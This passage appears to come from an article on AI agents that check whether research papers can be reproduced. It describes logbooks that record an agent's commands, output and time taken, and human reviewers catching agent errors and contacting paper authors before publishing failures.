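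Standard logbooks make the agent's work easier to check. In the ICML competition, each claim had its own page, and the software recorded the exact commands, the output and the time taken. A table at the front compared the scale and cost of the test with those of a full replication. A reader could see within a minute that an agent had used ten problems instead of 500. If the verdict is wrong, someone else can find the faulty step without starting again.

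People still have to decide whether a small test is a fair substitute for the real one and whether a discrepancy affects the paper's conclusion. They also have to catch the agent's mistakes. At STAI-X, reviewers compared every regenerated figure with the original by eye. In one case, the agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the authors' code.

Anyone checking a paper should also ask its authors about a failure before publishing it. The STAI-X reviewers sent 20 problems to the teams behind ten papers, and all ten teams updated their code. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 cases. In six of them, the agent had recommended closure because the teams had supplied the missing code, although it couldn't confirm the full result.
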